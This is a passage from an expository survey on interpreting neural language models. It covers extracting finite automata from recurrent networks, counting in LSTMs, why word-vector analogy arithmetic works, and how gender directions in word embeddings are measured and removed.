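The networks usually made errors on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings with up to 15 symbols, while the automaton made none. This makes the automaton useful for recovering the grammar, but a slightly inaccurate description of what the network does. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Omlin and Giles (1996), attributes such errors on long strings to instability, because the hidden states that stand for one automaton state can drift. Omlin and Giles gave an algorithm for setting a network's weights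 directly so that it implements a chosen automaton. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that rules could be extracted stably from second-order networks trained on a standard set of small grammars.

### Kolen's objection

Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network assumes that the network has something like discrete states. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the procedure can return an automaton even when the network has no such states.

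One of his examples is a network with three hidden units that outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, which any reasonable partition would treat as one state. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network can reach. A finer grid only delays the split. To an observer, the network seems to move at random to one of several next states, although it is deterministic. Formally, the 1,000 points were never the same state, because they lead to different future outputs.

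Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes l if it is on the left and r if it is on the right. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. Over wheels of many speeds, these sequences form a context-free language that a machine with a stack can recognise but a finite automaton cannot. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which requires a still more powerful machine. Kolen concluded that the researcher's choice of regions, not the physical system, determines which kind of machine the system appears to be.

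The wheel shows that a partition can create complexity, but not that all partitions are equally good. In the two-unit network above, any boundary between 0.01 and 0.99 gives the same automaton, and Giles and colleagues recovered the same ten states from two networks of different sizes. Kolen constructed his unstable network as an example, so it isn't evidence of how often training produces such instability. He accepted extraction as an engineering method for obtaining an automaton and discarding the network, but objected to the claim that the automaton explains the network.

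Some researchers responded by changing the network. Das and Mozer built a clustering step into training, assuming that each hidden state is a discrete state corrupted by noise. This makes an automaton easier to extract, but it doesn't show whether one can be extracted from a network trained without this step.

Other researchers defined states by their behavior instead of their position. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted state machines from a language-prediction network according to how its states function, without regard to its weights or architecture. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav (2018) used an algorithm by Dana Angluin that runs chosen strings through the network. It gives two strings different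 states only when the network accepts one and rejects the other after the same continuation is added to both. For example, the network above accepts both 0 and 1, but when another 1 is added, it accepts 01 and rejects 11, so 0 and 1 must lead to different states.

This comes close to the formal definition that Kolen wanted extraction methods to respect. It is hard to know when to stop, since nobody can test infinitely many strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav looked for disagreements by comparing the proposed automaton with a partition of the hidden states, which they refined as needed. The partition guides the search for errors but no longer defines the automaton's states. The search can still miss an error, and the result is always a finite automaton, even if the network does something no finite automaton can.

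### Text from a school reader

Natural text, unlike an artificial grammar, does not come with a correct automaton to find. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues tried to extract an automaton from a network trained on sentences from a first-year school reader of about 1950. They removed sentences that had relative clauses or more than eight words, which left 106, and replaced each word with one of ten categories, such as noun, verb or sentence boundary. They trained a network with nine hidden units to predict the next category, then clustered its states into 6 to 22 groups. When the same group and input led to several next groups, they kept the most frequent transition.

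| System | Correct predictions on the training text |
|---|---|
| Automaton with 6 states | 43% |
| Automaton with 8 states | 54% |
| Automaton with 18 states | 60% |
| Bigram model (one preceding category) | 48% |
| Trigram model (two preceding categories) | 62% |
| 4-gram model (three preceding categories) | 72% |
| The network | 69% |

The 8-state automaton is small enough to draw, and some of its structure is recognisable. Three of its states follow a noun, at average positions of 3.1, 5.7 and 6.5 in the sentence, so the network's states distinguish early nouns from late ones. But even the 18-state automaton was nine percentage points less accurate than the network, and adding more states did not help. At least on this text, the automaton left out a good part of what the network had learned. The trigram model scored slightly higher than the 18-state automaton and used 42 rules instead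 of 62. All scores are for the text used in training, so they do not show which system would predict new sentences best.

### Networks that count

For some languages, no finite automaton is large enough. The language aⁿbⁿ consists of any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton with ten states must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's between 0 and 10, say 4 and 7. If it accepts four a's followed by four b's, it must also accept seven a's followed by four b's. The same argument applies to any fixed number of states.

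A recurrent network can count better than a finite automaton because its hidden values are continuous. It could halve a value for each a and double it for each b, so that three a's turn 1 into 1/8 and three b's turn 1/8 back into 1. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A Recurrent Neural Network that Learns to Count*, trained a simple recurrent network on aⁿbⁿ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's) and found a counter of roughly this type. The network's state moved towards one point during the a's and away from another during the b's. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that learned to predict both context-free and context-sensitive languages through such movements.

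This kind of counting is also a problem for extraction. With ten intervals per unit, a grid puts 1/16 and every smaller value into the same cell, so it treats four a's and forty a's as one state. The network also needs greater precision for each additional a, and most early networks of this type could not generalise far beyond the lengths they had seen in training.

The LSTM has a simpler way to count. If the forget and input gates are both close to 1, each step adds the candidate value to the cell state, so a candidate near +1 or −1 makes it count up or down. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested this on balanced parentheses. For the string (()()), the number of open parentheses after each symbol is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and a closing parenthesis is allowed whenever the count is above zero. The networks had three hidden units and learned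 from 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. A test string was scored as correct only if the network predicted the allowed symbols at every step.

On new strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the median accuracy over ten runs was 100% for LSTMs and 7% for simple recurrent networks. An LSTM with a single hidden unit could also learn the task. A harder version interleaved six kinds of brackets, each balanced separately. LSTMs with eight units reached a median of 98% on the long strings. When Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell state of one of these networks, six of the eight values each rose and fell with the number of open brackets of one kind. An automaton for this network would need a different state for every combination of the six counts, so six counters give a shorter description. Suzgun and colleagues did not test whether changing one of these values would change the network's predictions.

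To recognise properly nested brackets of different kinds, a machine must remember the order in which they opened, for example on a stack. Counting is not enough, because ([]) and ([)] contain the same brackets but only ([]) is properly nested. LSTMs with four hidden units had a median accuracy of 31% on strings of up to 50 symbols and 0.2% on longer ones. Larger LSTMs might do better, at least on shallow nesting. The same small LSTMs learned to predict the last closing bracket of a properly nested string perfectly. However, their cell states showed a complicated form of counting and no sign of a stack, so their perfect accuracy was not evidence that they had learned the nested language.

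## What do word vectors encode, and why does analogy arithmetic sometimes work?

Researchers study how word vectors lie relative to one another, because a word vector is the same in every text and so has no sequence of states to turn into an automaton. Chater and Conkey had found that counts of neighbouring words yield much the same tree as a network's hidden states. Later work on word vectors made this link precise enough to derive from counts the famous result that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen".

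### From neighbours to vectors

The linguist Zellig Harris argued in *Distributional Structure* (1954) that words with different meanings occur in different surroundings. J. R. Firth, another linguist, wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Researchers now call this idea the distributional hypothesis.

*Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) described a method for searching documents that starts with a table of word counts, with a row for each word and a column for each document. Singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. Keeping only the first few hundred patterns leaves each word with a few hundred numbers, which serve as its vector. Two words that never share a document can still get similar vectors if they occur with the same other words.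 In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) used vectors computed from about 30,000 encyclopedia articles to answer 80 synonym questions from a test of English as a foreign language. Their answers were right 64% of the time, about the average for foreign applicants to American colleges.

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, learns from pairs of neighbouring words instead. Its most widely used version is skip-gram with negative sampling. Each word has one vector w for when it is the centre of attention and another vector c for when it is a neighbour. For every pair that occurs in the text, the program also draws k words at random, with vectors n₁ to n_k, and adjusts the numbers to increase

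log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · n_k)

Here σ is again the logistic function. The first term is large when w and c point in similar directions, and the others are large when w points away from the random words. Training therefore adjusts the vectors to separate real neighbours from random words. Each step requires only k + 1 dot products and no softmax over the whole vocabulary, so training is fast enough for billions of words.

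GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced in 2014, counts first and fits afterwards. If X is the number of times two words occur near each other, GloVe minimises the sum over all pairs of

f(X) × (w · c + b + b′ − log X)²

The constants b and b′, one for each word, account for how common the words are. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for larger counts, so a pair that occurs ten times has a weight of 0.18. Pennington and colleagues motivated the design with ratios of probabilities. In their data, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely near "steam" as near "ice". For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio was close to 1. The ratios show more clearly than the probabilities themselves which words distinguish ice from steam.

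### The first analogy test

The first analogy result came from a recurrent language model. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained one on 320 million words of broadcast news and took its input weights as word vectors. They wrote 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" To answer, a program computes

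y = better − good + rough

and returns the word whose vector has the largest cosine with y. With 1,600 numbers per word, the vectors gave the right answer to 39.6% of the questions. The score was 62% for verbs but only 29% for nouns and 24% for adjectives. Vectors from latent semantic analysis of the same text reached 16.5% at best. A random guess would almost never succeed, because the program chooses from tens of thousands of words. Nobody had trained the network on analogies.

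A second and larger test accompanied word2vec. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, count 8,869 questions about meaning in it, such as capitals and countries, and 10,675 about grammar. They ran both tests on the GloVe vectors of 2014, trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news:

| Numbers per word | Google test | 2013 test of grammatical forms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 35.5% |
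| 100 | 63.1% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 69.8% | 59.5% |
| 300 | 71.7% | 61.4% |

New vectors that Carlson and colleagues trained on more recent text scored about the same at 300 numbers per word, with 71.8% and 59.4%.

### Why the differences can match

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the word2vec objective asks for. Suppose that w occurs N_w times, that w and c occur together N_wc times, and that a random draw yields c with probability P(c). The part of the objective that depends on the product x = w · c is then

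N_wc log σ(x) + k N_w P(c) log σ(−x)

Its slope is N_wc σ(−x) − k N_w P(c) σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, the slope is zero when

e^x = N_wc / (k N_w P(c))

The fraction N_wc/N_w is the probability of c near w. Dividing it by P(c) shows how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance, and the logarithm of the result is their pointwise mutual information, or PMI. At the optimum, therefore,

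w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

For the difference between two words, both P(c) and k cancel:

king · c − queen · c = log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)]

The arithmetic works if "king" differs from "queen" by the same ratios as "man" from "woman". In this made-up table, the middle columns give the number of times each neighbour occurs per 10,000 neighbouring words:

| Neighbour | man | woman | king | queen | log₂ (man/woman) | log₂ (king/queen) |
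|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 80 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| she | 10 | 80 | 5 | 40 | −3 | −3 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| street | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| album | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0 | −3 |

In the first four rows the two log-ratios are equal, although kings and men have quite different neighbours. For these rows

(king − man + woman − queen) · c = 0

If this held for every neighbour, and the neighbours' vectors spanned the whole space, the sum in brackets would be zero, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would equal "queen" exactly. The last row breaks the pattern because Queen is also a rock band. Such a mismatch moves the actual vector for "queen" away from the predicted point.

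The derivation leaves two gaps. First, real ratios match only roughly. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) proves the linear relationship for vectors that factorise PMI, with explicit error terms. Second, vectors can reproduce every PMI value only if each has as many numbers as the PMI table has linearly independent rows. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) derives the arithmetic from matching ratios for vectors of this size. Vectors used in practice have a few hundred numbers each, for vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of words, so the derivation alone cannot explain their success.

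### What the test measures

The standard analogy test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen (2016), in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies*, and Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that without this rule the word nearest the result is usually one from the question. For "king" minus "man" plus "woman", it would often be "king".

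A made-up example in two dimensions shows how much the rule can hide. The vocabulary has five words:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| man | (1.0, 1.0) |
| woman | (1.2, 1.6) |
| king | (5.0, 1.0) |
| queen | (5.0, 3.0) |
| bread | (−3.0, 2.0) |

"King" minus "man" plus "woman" gives the point (5.2, 1.6), which is 0.63 from "king" and 1.41 from "queen". The program would answer "king" if the rule did not exclude the words in the question. With the rule, it answers "queen" because that is the nearest remaining word to "king", and the difference between "man" and "woman" does not affect the answer here. If the program subtracts that difference instead of adding it, the result is (4.8, 0.4), and "queen" is still the nearest allowed word.

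Linzen therefore proposed baselines for the test. One ignores the first pair and returns the nearest neighbour of the third word. This baseline answered many questions correctly for some relations, including singular and plural nouns. He also reversed the questions. If the two differences matched, the arithmetic should work equally well in both directions, but for some relations the accuracy changed considerably. Rogers, Drozd and Li found that success depended heavily on how close the words already were. They used a broader test with 40 relations. The method worked much better for inflections, such as verb forms, than for word formation or for relations such as synonyms and opposites.

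Some of the effect remains after these corrections. In Linzen's comparison, the full arithmetic still did better than the nearest neighbour for many relations, so the difference between the first two words carries information. The failures also fit the derivation. A plural noun appears with "are" and "these" more often than its singular does, whatever the noun, so the ratios are similar from pair to pair. By contrast, no fixed set of neighbours becomes more common both from "hot" to "cold" and from "rich" to "poor". A high score on the standard test is therefore poor evidence that vectors encode relations in general, but the vector difference is roughly constant for relations that have a consistent effect on neighbouring words.

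### Which patterns a short vector keeps

Levy and Goldberg's formula gives the ideal value of each product but does not determine which approximation word2vec reaches when its vectors have too few dimensions to match those values exactly. The approximation with the smallest squared error performs much worse on analogies than word2vec does. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, so a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur.

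Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered the question for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its objective with a polynomial that approximates it when the vectors are short, used one vector per word instead of two, and chose the weights of word pairs so that all pairs count equally. Training then amounts to a least-squares fit of the products w_i · w_j to the table

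M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be by chance. M is close to PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts. A pair that occurs twice as often as chance predicts has M = 0.67 and a PMI of 0.69 in natural logarithms. But M cannot fall below −2, so pairs that do not occur together no longer dominate the fit.

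The best fit keeps the top eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector here is a list with one number for each word, which M multiplies by a constant λ, as the covariance matrix did in Elman's principal component analysis. The eigenvectors with the largest λ account for the most structure in the table. If v_k(i) is the number for word i in the k-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, a word's vector in d dimensions is

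w_i = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

apart from a rotation of the whole space, which changes no distances or angles. The equations also give the order of learning. When training starts from very small values, the k-th pattern takes a time of about (1/λ_k) ln(λ_k/s_k²) to appear, where s_k² is its initial size. A pattern with twice the eigenvalue therefore appears in roughly half the time, and the vectors fill one dimension after another.

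Karkada and colleagues trained their simplified model and word2vec on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. The two learned similar patterns in a similar order and did about equally well on standard tests. Each of the top patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic. The proof covers only the simplified model, and the fitting problem with arbitrary weights is computationally intractable in general, so the evidence that the results extend to word2vec is how closely the two models matched. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a similar account of training on next-word prediction, in which concepts also emerge as principal components of the training text's statistics.

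### Attributes and parallelograms

If the vectors consist of the top eigenvectors, whether analogy arithmetic works depends on the table of co-occurrences. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, an attribute multiplies the frequency of a pair by 1 + s if the two words agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ. With strengths s₁ = 0.5 for royalty and s₂ = 0.2 for gender, "king" and "queen" occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, and "king" and "woman" 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often.

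For these four words, the table of ratios P_ij/(P_i P_j) has four eigenvectors, which give the following coordinates:

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −√s₁ | −√s₂ | √(s₁s₂) |
| woman | 1 | −√s₁ | √s₂ | −√(s₁s₂) |
| king | 1 | √s₁ | −√s₂ | −√(s₁s₂) |
| queen | 1 | √s₁ | √s₂ | √(s₁s₂) |

With only the first two coordinates, "king" and "queen" have the same vector. With three, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" exactly. The fourth coordinate breaks this equality, because it is −3√(s₁s₂) in the sum and √(s₁s₂) in "queen". Longer vectors can therefore be worse for analogies. Taking logarithms removes the problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The PMI table then has a separate term for each attribute and none for combinations, so the analogy holds exactly whatever the strengths are. This explains why methods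 that use logarithms do better at analogies.

Korchinski and colleagues tested the predictions on vectors computed from Wikipedia's co-occurrence table for 10,000 words. Analogy accuracy was higher with the logarithms of the ratios than with the raw ratios, and it levelled off as they added dimensions. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the word nearest to the result of the arithmetic in the whole vocabulary, including the words in the question. In simulations, the analogies still held with random noise and with 85% of the words removed.

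The theory also explains an otherwise odd finding. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed from the training text the sentences containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies persisted. The model with d attributes has 2^d words, and its eigenvalues are about 2^d in size. Deleting all pairs that differ only in one particular attribute alters one entry in each row of the table, which changes the eigenvalues by at most about 2^(d/2). With 12 attributes, the change is at most about 64, while the eigenvalues are about 4,096. Gender affects a word's relation to the whole vocabulary, so deleting the word's link to one partner makes little difference. Accuracy also fell only slightly when Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the relevant pairs in the Wikipedia table.

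The assumptions are too simple for real vocabulary. Few attributes are independent, and a word such as "bank" has several meanings with different attributes. Most words are also neither male nor female. An extension of the model adds a neutral value for such words and still produces the same contrast between the other two values.

### Months, years and trees

Some properties are a matter of degree. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. "January" and "March" would then co-occur as often, relative to chance, as "June" and "August". In the table M for the twelve months, each row would be the previous row shifted by one place, wrapping around from December to January.

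The eigenvectors of any table of this kind are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first pair goes through one cycle per year and gives month number m the coordinates

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Later pairs go through two, three or more cycles and add smaller ripples. For an exponential decline in co-occurrence, the amplitude of the n-th wave is proportional to

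1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly the decline happens. With σ = 1, which corresponds to six months, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them. It also predicts smooth variation across a map for place names.

The researchers tested this on vectors for 25,000 words, computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle. The researchers left out "May" when choosing the axes because it is also a verb. The years formed an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles concern those years that the symmetry breaks. Similar shapes appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer language model.

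They then replaced every co-occurrence between two months by its chance value. In 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Their order can be recovered from other seasonal words, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding a set of number words was not. This is good evidence that the circle reflects the vocabulary as a whole. The theory predicts the absolute size of the waves less accurately. For simplicity, it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of them are negative in the Wikipedia table.

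Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the approach to categories within categories, such as birds within animals. They use WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and assume that average co-occurrence is positive and declines with the number of links between two words. A reduced example with four words shows the consequence. "Flower" and "tree" are both plants, and "bird" and "fish" are both animals. Let M be 1.0 for a word with itself, 0.5 within a category and 0.2 between categories:

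| Eigenvector (flower, tree, bird, fish) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.0 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.9 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.0 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1 | plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | flower from tree |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | bird from fish |

The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones whenever words in the same category occur together more often than words in different categories. Nava and Wyart prove the corresponding result for binary trees of any depth that also include the general words. Short vectors should therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

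To test this, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 nouns from WordNet for each starting word and compared the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors with the predicted ones. The match was much closer than for the same vectors with shuffled labels, both in word2vec-style vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. It was not exact, because individual pairs of words deviate from the average decline. An approximately hierarchical arrangement can thus come from word statistics alone, with no separate mechanism for representing categories. However, the selection of words favours a clean result, because they kept only nouns whose meaning was unambiguous within the candidate set and simplified WordNet, where a noun can belong to several categories, so that each noun had a single parent.

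## Can a single concept be isolated in a word vector, or removed from it?

In the simplest theory of analogies, gender has a coordinate of its own. If real word vectors worked this way, a researcher could read a word's gender association from one number and remove the association by setting that number to zero. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers tried both. Others split each vector into a few parts from a shared list, without choosing a concept beforehand.

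### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word and every vector scaled to length 1. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and took the dot product of each occupation's vector with the result. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. Ten American crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the dot products was 0.51. GloVe vectors trained on a different text put the occupations in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

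A single pair of words gives an unreliable direction, because words have other uses, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore subtracted the word vectors in each of ten pairs, including woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the principal components of the differences. The first component, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction g. It accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than the first component of ten random vectors would. The differences were not parallel, so g only approximates their directions.

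The vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", although "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, so counting these phrases would have given a different result. The vector depends on all the words that appear near "nurse", not just on "male" and "female".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured associations with sets of words instead of a direction. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as female and male names, they computed

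s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over the words in A and b over those in B. They then compared the total of s for one group of words, such as "home" and "marriage", with the total for another, such as "salary" and "office". To judge whether the difference could be chance, they reassigned the words between the two groups at random and counted how often the difference was at least as large. The vectors associated female names with family and the arts, and male names with careers and science. For about 50 occupations, the association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual share of women in the job.

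### Ratings of size and danger

The same arithmetic works for properties other than gender. In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) built a size scale by subtracting each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge" and averaging the nine differences. Projecting the vectors for animals onto this scale ranks the animals by size, and a scale from "safe" to "dangerous" ranks them by danger. Dolphins and alligators should be close in size but far apart in danger, and a single similarity score cannot show both.

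For each of 52 combinations of a category and a property, 25 people rated the category's items (usually 50) on a slider from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47, with a range from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. The median correlation between one rater and the rest was 0.76, so part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people. When the projections used only the "large" end of the scale, the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the "small" end it fell to zero.

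The scales are approximate, because a different pair of opposites would give a noticeably different direction. On average, each of the nine lines for one property was 57 degrees from the mean of the other eight, whereas lines for different properties were nearly at right angles to each other. These difference directions are now standard in work on large language models, as Barenholtz (2026) notes in *World Properties without World Models*.

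### Removing the direction

To delete the gender component of a word w, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted its projection on g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Since g has length 1, w′ · g = w · g − w · g = 0. In this made-up example in two dimensions, g is (0.8, 0.6):

| Word | w | w · g | w′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.90, 0.30) | 0.90 | (0.18, −0.24) |
| receptionist | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.70 | (0.24, −0.32) |
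| captain | (−0.70, 0.10) | −0.50 | (−0.30, 0.40) |
| architect | (−0.66, −0.12) | −0.60 | (−0.18, 0.24) |

For "nurse", the calculation is (0.90, 0.30) − 0.90 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.18, −0.24). Bolukbasi and colleagues then scaled each vector back to length 1. They kept the gender component in words such as "mother", and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both words in the pair.

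To test the result, they had a program generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he". Crowd workers judged 19% of them stereotyped before the removal and 6% after. The female counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy hardly changed. The analogies exaggerate the original problem somewhat, because here too the program could not return "doctor" as its own counterpart. The projections of occupations do not have this weakness.

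### What the other dimensions still reveal

In the table above, every w′ has a projection of zero on g, yet the first number is positive for "nurse" and "receptionist" and negative for "captain" and "architect", so anyone can still use it to sort the words correctly. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same in real vectors. They tested the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and a version of GloVe by Zhao and colleagues (2018), whose training concentrates gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. Their main tests left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen".

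| Test | Bolukbasi: before | After | Zhao: standard GloVe | Gender number dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters, agreement with original gender association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 words, accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Professions: correlation of original association with number of male-associated neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

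Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests. The clustering result is the more striking of the two because the program received no gender labels.

The formula for the removal explains why so much survived. For two words w and v,

w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

In the Google News vectors, the absolute cosine between an occupation word and g averaged only 0.08. Removing g from two such words changes their similarity by 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, so "nurse" keeps neighbours such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Similarities between strongly gendered words change more.

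Gonen and Goldberg labeled each word by its original projection on the difference between "he" and "she". Their tests therefore show that the other dimensions largely predict the deleted projection, but not that all of that information is about gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both have a male association but are similar for a different reason. If a text links nursing with women, a program can guess gender from any vector with information about nursing. The distinction matters little for a program that screens job applications, because it could learn to prefer words associated with men even if it never used g.

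### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used a classifier to find the directions to remove. They trained a linear classifier to predict the gender association, removed the direction it used from the vectors, and repeated the process with a new classifier. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learned directions also worked better than chosen ones. Ten rounds reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between pairs such as "woman" and "man" reduced it only to 80.7%.

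The procedure also dealt with some of the problems that Gonen and Goldberg had found. The clusters no longer matched gender, and the associations of male and female names with careers, family, science and the arts were no longer statistically significant. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. A linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary, so groups it cannot separate may still be separable with a curved one. A profession's neighbours also still reflected its original gender association, with the correlation falling only from 0.852 to 0.734.

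Each round removes dimensions from the vectors. In the two-dimensional example, a second classifier would use the direction (0.6, −0.8), and removing it would leave all four words at (0, 0). With 300 dimensions, the loss is less obvious. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict a person's profession from a short online biography, represented as the sum of its word vectors. Repeated projection about halved the difference between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly, from 0.184 to 0.089, but reduced overall accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%.

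Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) casts doubt on this, reporting that one projection, based on the means of the two groups, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds and disturbed the rest of the space less. When two groups have the same mean, every linear score has the same average in both, so a linear classifier has little information for telling them apart. The number of rounds may therefore depend more on how the directions were found than on how many there are. Neither a single projection nor repeated ones can stop a non-linear classifier, so *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced the linear classifiers with neural networks. Each of these methods protects only against the kind of classifier it was designed for.

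### An ambiguous word as a sum of its senses

Projection requires a researcher to choose the concept first. Sparse coding instead learns a dictionary of vectors and describes each word as a sum of a few of them. Neuroscientists and engineers had used it to analyse images, and Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used it to find the meanings of ambiguous words.

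They assumed that a text drifts slowly from topic to topic. If a vector c stands for the current topic, a word w appears with a probability proportional to e^(c · w). Under this assumption, a word's vector is approximately the average of the vectors around it, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for all words. Suppose that "tie" occurs f₁ times as clothing and f₂ times as a drawn match. Its average surroundings are then a weighted mean of the surroundings of the two senses, and multiplying by a matrix preserves such a mean:

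v_tie ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) × v_clothing + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) × v_match

If 700 of a word's 1,000 occurrences refer to clothing, the clothing sense has a weight of 0.7 and the other sense has a weight of 0.3. A sense that accounts for 1% of a word's uses contributes very little to the word's vector, so that sense would be hard to recover.

To test the formula, Arora and colleagues picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, and trained a vector for it. The invented word thus had two senses whose vectors were already known. With GloVe, the average cosine between the trained vector and the predicted sum was 0.91 for 1,000 pairs, and still 0.77 when invented words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. But two random words are usually unrelated, unlike the senses of many real words.

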